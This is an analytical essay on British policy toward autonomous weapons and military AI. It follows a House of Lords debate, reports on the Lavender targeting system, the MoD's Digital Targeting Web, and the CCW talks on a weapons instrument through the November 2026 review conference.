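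Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, did not want the committee to deny British forces the benefits of "ethical autonomy", a phrase he did not define. He argued that AI offers so much advantage that Britain "would be mad" not to exploit it, even though regulation will constrain British forces in ways that will not trouble many potential enemies. He also said that the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force remarkably well, in stark contrast to financial services.

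Lord Houghton called the need to preserve the pre-eminence of human agency perhaps the committee's most important finding, and said that humans would "nearly always" be the deciding factor where an ethical or legal constraint applied. "Nearly always" leaves room for exceptions such as Attlee's jammed drone, and Lord Houghton didn't say what should happen in that case. His confidence in existing discipline also depends on people having time to apply it, and recent reports from Gaza had put that in doubt.

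### Lavender

Four peers referred to Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Lord Lisvane called the reports clear evidence that international agreement was urgent. The Bishop of Newcastle spoke of a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets, and quoted an intelligence officer: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Baroness Hodgson named the system, Lavender, and said that each target had reportedly received 20 seconds' consideration. Lord Clement-Jones also named Lavender, and asked how the government assessed such systems under IHL.

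The figures come from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published on 3 April 2024, sixteen days before the debate. The Guardian, which had seen the accounts in advance, ran its own story the same day, and the bishop's wording matches it. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The 20-second figure came from one officer describing his own practice, which was mainly to check that the target was a man. Baroness Hodgson made it sound like a general rule. According to the sources, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

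The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It told The Guardian that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law. The two accounts differ most over what the analysts did, which outsiders cannot easily check.

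By the officers' account, a human approved the strikes and could refuse them, but had very little control because he had almost nothing on which to base a refusal. At 20 seconds per name, one person working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 names in just over five weeks. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of those names would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch few of them.

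Like the targeting software in Daragh Murray's example, Lavender falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. A government could therefore use a similar system without breaking any promise it had made about autonomous weapons. The British formula should in principle prevent this, because it requires closer human involvement in a crowded city. But it does not specify how long a person must spend on a target or what independent evidence that person must see.

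A later American case, the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab, raises the same concern. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation of the bombing. Officials told Bloomberg that matching potential targets to known sites took days, compared with weeks or months in earlier conflicts, and that more than a thousand targets had to be reassessed and approved. Palantir, whose software armed forces use for targeting, has repeatedly said that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The pace shows how little scrutiny each approval may involve when so many are needed, though it doesn't prove that software caused the bombing.

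### The promise since the debate

The MoD had told the committee that it would publish rules for putting its AI ethics principles into practice in "early 2024". It published them that November, under the new Labour government, as Joint Service Publication 936, on "dependable" AI. Labour kept the Conservatives' formula. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* quotes the MoD as still requiring context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is too harsh, since the formula rules out a weapon with no human involvement, but the complaint that nobody can tell how the policy will work in practice is harder to answer.

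Meanwhile the army has been buying software for the part of targeting where human judgement matters most. In July 2025 the MoD invited companies to develop AI that supports the "Decide" element of its targeting cycle, and 26 of them won contracts. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions "significantly" erode human oversight and would inevitably mean more civilian casualties. The claim about casualties goes beyond the evidence. Software that sorts data quickly could also give officers longer to think about each target, if commanders use the time saved to check targets rather than to attack more of them.

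British plans emphasise speed. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the government published in summer 2026, allots £1.8 billion over four years to a Digital Targeting Web. This will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", so that information from a drone or satellite can quickly reach whoever decides on an attack and then the weapon that carries it out. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the first elements of the Web were due in 2026. The plan allots a further £370 million to ASGARD, an army system already in use in Estonia that shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it.

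The plan also funds armed autonomous drones to fly beside Apache helicopters, and work on swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. Its sections on the targeting web and on AI do not specify what a person must approve before any of these systems attacks. They promise "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and on its responsible use. The MoD had issued its publication on dependable AI about a year and a half earlier.

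Another official document, the *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, tells developers to "Assume automation; prove trust". They are to design for "machine-speed operations", with rules written into the software, explanations of its outputs and audit trails that nobody can alter. Such records would improve accountability, because an investigator could see what the system recommended and what the officer did about it. They would have shown, for example, whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a name. But they do not slow the decision down, and a process that runs at machine speed leaves a person little time to think.

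Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, support faster targeting but share part of this worry. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends delegating authority so that forces can act quickly, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, says the project could transform the armed forces but will depend partly on trust. The UK Defence Journal reported a RUSI warning that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time risk "excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that win wars. The number of decisions each officer has to make can also change a great deal, even if modern targeting policy is, as one senior policymaker told the researchers, "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades.

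The ministers responsible have also changed. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Wes Streeting replaced Dan Jarvis as Defence Secretary soon after Jarvis signed the investment plan, and that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. The new government has kept the same direction, and Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) observes that it has "doubled down on its ambitions for AI".

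### The ethics panel

If the MoD decides case by case how much human involvement is appropriate, it helps to have someone outside the ministry who can disagree. The Earl of Minto offered the AI ethics advisory panel for this purpose, and said the MoD was looking at ways to bring in more external experts on sensitive cases. The newly published minutes of all six of the panel's meetings so far let outsiders see what it had discussed. But the panel could only advise, and six meetings could not have covered many of the MoD's 250 or so AI projects.

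The panel has reportedly not met since December 2025. The investment plan instead mentions a new AI Expert Advisory Group in a paragraph about recruiting specialists and building up the Defence AI Centre. That paragraph gives the group no role in ethics or human control.

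## Whether existing law is enough

The government's case against a new international instrument, which runs through both its written reply and the Earl of Minto's speech, has four steps:

1. IHL applies to every weapon, whatever technology the weapon uses.
2. IHL therefore already prohibits the unlawful uses that worried the committee.
3. States that disregard IHL would disregard a new instrument too, while the UK would obey it.
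4. Swift agreement on an instrument would therefore restrain the UK and leave its enemies free, which the minister called "a gift to our adversaries".

The United Kingdom made the legal part of this case most fully in its 2024 submission to the UN, where it wrote that there was "no gap in the application of IHL" to autonomy in weapons. It noted that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review new weapons (Article 36) and to have legal advisers available to commanders (Article 82). It added that autonomous systems could improve compliance with IHL, since better and faster analysis could protect civilians.

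Hardly anyone disputes that IHL applies to these weapons, but people disagree about how much guidance it gives. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Two lawyers applying the same rules could reach different conclusions about such an attack. One might conclude that IHL forbids it because nobody can judge whether it is proportionate, while the other might think it enough for the commander to know the area, the time limit and the type of target.

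Austria raised this problem at a UN meeting in September 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate wanted legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". The committee had made much the same request when it called for an international consensus on the criteria a system must meet to comply with IHL. The government's first two steps don't answer that request, because a law can apply to a weapon even if it is unclear what the law requires.

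### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 reviews are the main way a state checks whether a weapon is lawful before using it. Reviewers have to decide whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. The UK Government told the committee that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon, and that its reviews were not simple "review and release" events.

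Repeating a weapon's review after each material change works for software that changes only when someone updates it. A system that keeps learning in the field may treat the same target differently a month later, even though nobody has updated it. Each change might be too small to count as material, but together they could produce a weapon that behaves differently from the one the reviewers examined.

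The committee therefore wanted the government to set thresholds for triggering a new review and to show Parliament that its review system worked. The government accepted that "learning systems" might develop new behaviour and that its reviews would have to adapt. It said it was working on the problem with experts and other countries, but gave no threshold.

The MoD could avoid much of the difficulty by switching off learning before deployment and reviewing each retrained version as a new weapon. If it wanted a weapon to learn in use, it could regularly test the software on a fixed set of cases and withdraw it if the results changed by more than a set threshold. Neither measure needs a treaty. But because each state reviews its own weapons, a British threshold would not affect careless reviews elsewhere, whereas agreed international criteria might.

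### The proposed instrument and the UK's own record

In its report, the committee asked for an "effective" instrument that preserved human moral agency and prohibited systems that could not comply with IHL, but it did not insist on a treaty. Lord Lisvane told the House that the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarified how IHL applies, and that each had its advocates.

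The UK had already co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons at the CCW in March 2023, including articles on preventing weapons that by their nature cannot be used in accordance with IHL and on measures to ensure accountability. It had also proposed an authoritative statement of how IHL applies to these weapons, together with agreed best practice. In May 2023 the UK and 51 other states acknowledged in a joint statement that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons.

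In November 2023, about two weeks before the committee reported, the UK joined the consensus on a new mandate for the CCW's group of government experts. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The government cited this mandate in its reply as evidence of its leading role.

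Ministers cannot have believed that every instrument would help Britain's adversaries, since they were helping to draft one. The most charitable reading is that they objected to haste and to new binding law, and would have welcomed a document that restated existing law. But such a document would have met the committee's request, so the minister rejected a stronger proposal than the one the committee had made.

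The UK had earlier backed the wording that it refused to adopt as a definition, which also weakens its case against having one. The group Article 36 (2023) quotes a joint paper that the US submitted to the CCW with British support. The paper described autonomous weapons systems in the same words, from "once activated" to "by an operator", that the committee later proposed for "fully" autonomous ones.

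Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* (2024) accused the Conservatives of failing to take bold steps, but credited the UK with "constructive contributions" to the talks over the previous decade. That seems fair, because the UK helped to work out what an instrument might contain while opposing a treaty that would make it binding.

Lord Clement-Jones ended his speech with seven questions, most of them about this position. The minister said he would answer by letter, but the transcript on Parallel Parliament shows that he touched on five of them in his own speech.

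| Lord Clement-Jones's question | The Earl of Minto's answer in the debate |
|---|---|
| Will the UK back the call by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC for a binding instrument by 2026? | It does not support swift agreement on an instrument |
| How will it engage at the Vienna conference later that month? | None |
| What does the use of AI targeting systems imply under IHL? | None |
| How would new law threaten British defence interests? | Adversaries would use it to constrain responsible states |
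| What prevents the UK from adopting a definition? | A definition would not strengthen lawful use, and others could exploit it |
| What will ensure human involvement throughout a system's life? | Control by trained people, and new governance rules that year |
| Will the UK continue to work through the CCW? | Yes, as the most appropriate forum |

The Vienna conference drew more than 900 representatives from 140 countries, according to Computer Weekly. The question about targeting systems mattered more, given what several peers had said about Lavender. In its 2024 submission, the UK wrote that international humanitarian law applies to everything that armed forces use in "the planning and conduct of hostilities". That must include targeting software, but the submission does not assess it.

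### Three reasons for doubt

Lord Hamilton cited evidence to the committee that states had not agreed to tighten international humanitarian law (IHL), and said he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front". He told the House not to look to IHL "as an answer to our problems". Ministers thought IHL was the answer, though both views led to the same policy.

The Earl of Erroll gave the example of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets, many of which do not explode at first and later kill civilians. The UK has joined it, but he pointed out that "one or two very serious countries", including an ally, have not. This fits the third step of the government's argument well. But he also said he agreed with the convention "absolutely", because of the weapons' terrible aftermath.

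The government evidently agrees with it too. In its *Working paper* (2025) for that year's CCW meeting, it promised to keep urging other states to join. So neither the earl nor ministers think uneven compliance is enough reason to refuse a ban. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up than cluster munitions because they are more useful, particularly if enemies can jam every drone that needs a pilot, and this would be true even if every state kept its promises.

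Lord Stevens preferred the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments that includes safeguards based on ethics and IHL. He said more than 50 countries had endorsed it, including the US, France and the UK. He regretted that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had not, and wanted work to continue on widening its reach. He also praised the Royal Navy for applying the existing law of the sea to uncrewed vessels without waiting for new law.

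The declaration covers military AI in general, which fits his view that AI is not a separate kind of weapon. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) similarly warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. However, the states that the sceptics fear most have not joined the declaration, which is the same weakness they see in a treaty. The declaration puts the UK at less of a disadvantage than a treaty would, but only because it is not binding.

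### AI in nuclear command

The committee's proposed ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications would cover the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The government promised only that human political control of British nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The Earl of Minto called on other nuclear states to make the same commitment.

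Under that promise, a prime minister would decide whether to launch. But AI could still analyse the sensor data and report that an attack was under way to a prime minister who had only minutes to respond. The committee's ban would rule this out. Lord Lisvane worried mostly about this earlier stage. He said that AI would shorten the time for decisions, that someone might hack it or poison its training data, and that people might mistake its statistical correlations for facts. Any of these could mislead a leader who remained fully in control.

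Lord Stevens told anyone who doubted the need for human control to look up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov's job was to check an automated warning before it went to his superiors. He was not a politician, so AI could take over that job without breaking the British promise to keep nuclear weapons under human political control. The Earl of Erroll, recalling a similar false alarm in the United States, thought that AI might have spotted the error more easily than a person, or might have "done the opposite".

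A complete ban would have drawbacks, some of which Lord Lisvane listed himself. Machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect the communications network from cyberattack. Other states would also find it very hard to check what software a nuclear power was using. A narrower ban could prohibit using AI to decide whether an attack is happening but allow using it to search the network for intruders. Neither the committee's recommendation nor the government's promise includes that distinction.

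International commitments have since moved towards the government's version. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is close to the commitment the minister had requested, and it does not cover AI in warning systems.

### Votes in New York

Diplomats have discussed whether to make new law at the UN General Assembly in New York and the CCW in Geneva. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block its resolutions on these weapons, but they are not binding.

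In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted overwhelmingly for a resolution on the "urgent need" for international action. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December. Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the UK's support for the resolution, and the UK's 2024 submission contributed to the UN report that it requested. The First Committee adopted further resolutions in 2024 and 2025. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) dates the 2025 resolution to 6 November and links to an announcement by the campaign Stop Killer Robots that 156 states had supported it.

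In May 2025 the UN General Assembly held its first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons. According to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, officials hoped that these consultations would pressure military powers, which feared that rules would reduce their battlefield advantage. The Assembly could also discuss human rights and armed groups, which the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does not cover.

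### Drafting in Geneva

The UK has consistently preferred the CCW. In 2024 it called the convention's consensus rule "crucial", arguing that any rules should apply to all the countries likely to develop these weapons, and that those countries should therefore negotiate them. Consensus addresses the sceptics' worry about rules that bind only the law-abiding, but it also gives those same countries a veto. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* had warned that Russia was already using the consensus rule as a veto.

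The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a draft, or "rolling text", by their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 14 NATO members joined the statement, but the UK did not.

In its working paper that November, the UK called the draft the "best opportunity" for the group to fulfil its mandate, but proposed using the text for "further discussions and deliberations", not for negotiating a treaty. The same month, an MP asked whether the Foreign Office supported treaty negotiations in 2027. In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the minister Stephen Doughty restated the experts' mandate without saying yes or no, and praised the CCW as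 "inclusive, expert and consensus based". The CCW's annual meeting that month had lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The UK was disappointed that the meeting had dealt only with administrative matters.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, and requires human judgement and control. The UK "warmly" welcomed the report. The British government had therefore accepted an international characterisation of these weapons while it still had no definition of its own, and this had not led to a ban.

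States weakened the text to reach agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on this. The text lost its references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to making them predictable and explainable. The UK's own policy relies on ethical principles and on human control from the design stage onwards, so the cuts removed ideas that it regards as essential.

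### The review conference of November 2026

At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because IHL already applied in full, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. This was very close to the British argument of 2024, although the UK, unlike Russia, was asking for new international norms and standards.

The UK then asked for a new mandate that built on the experts' results, had "broad support" and preserved the consensus. Austria, unlike the UK, asked for treaty negotiations, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing.

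Russia blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) had reported that the US would oppose treaty talks. At the conference, the US proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

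*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened. On Friday the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included an instruction to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three the prohibitions had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Government experts will report back in 2028.

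The most direct account of the British role comes from two EU diplomats, who told Politico that the UK had resisted binding rules along with the US, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The diplomats were anonymous and were describing other countries' positions, but their account fits the UK's earlier statements.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the mandate "an empty agreement". The Swiss view is defensible, because the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But any state can still prevent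 the instrument from becoming binding.

Lord Hamilton's prediction has been fairly accurate. The 2026 deadline that Lord Clement-Jones mentioned will pass without a treaty, and states have not tightened international humanitarian law. Lord Hamilton's phrase "nothing whatever" was too strong, since states have agreed on a description of the weapons and a requirement of human control. The failure to agree on a treaty does not show that existing law is enough, because nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and the consensus rule let a few prevent negotiations on them.

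The Earl of Minto's argument that a binding instrument would help Britain's adversaries is hard to reconcile with how hard Russia worked to stop one. Russia could have let other states bind themselves and stayed out, but it did not behave as though it expected to benefit. It may have feared political pressure to comply, or wanted to keep the subject in a forum where it has a veto. The argument remains untested because no such instrument exists.

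States that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as others did for cluster munitions in 2008. The UK took part in those talks and signed the convention, although Russia and the United States stayed away. To do the same for autonomous weapons, the UK would have to stop insisting that the countries most likely to build them must agree to the rules.
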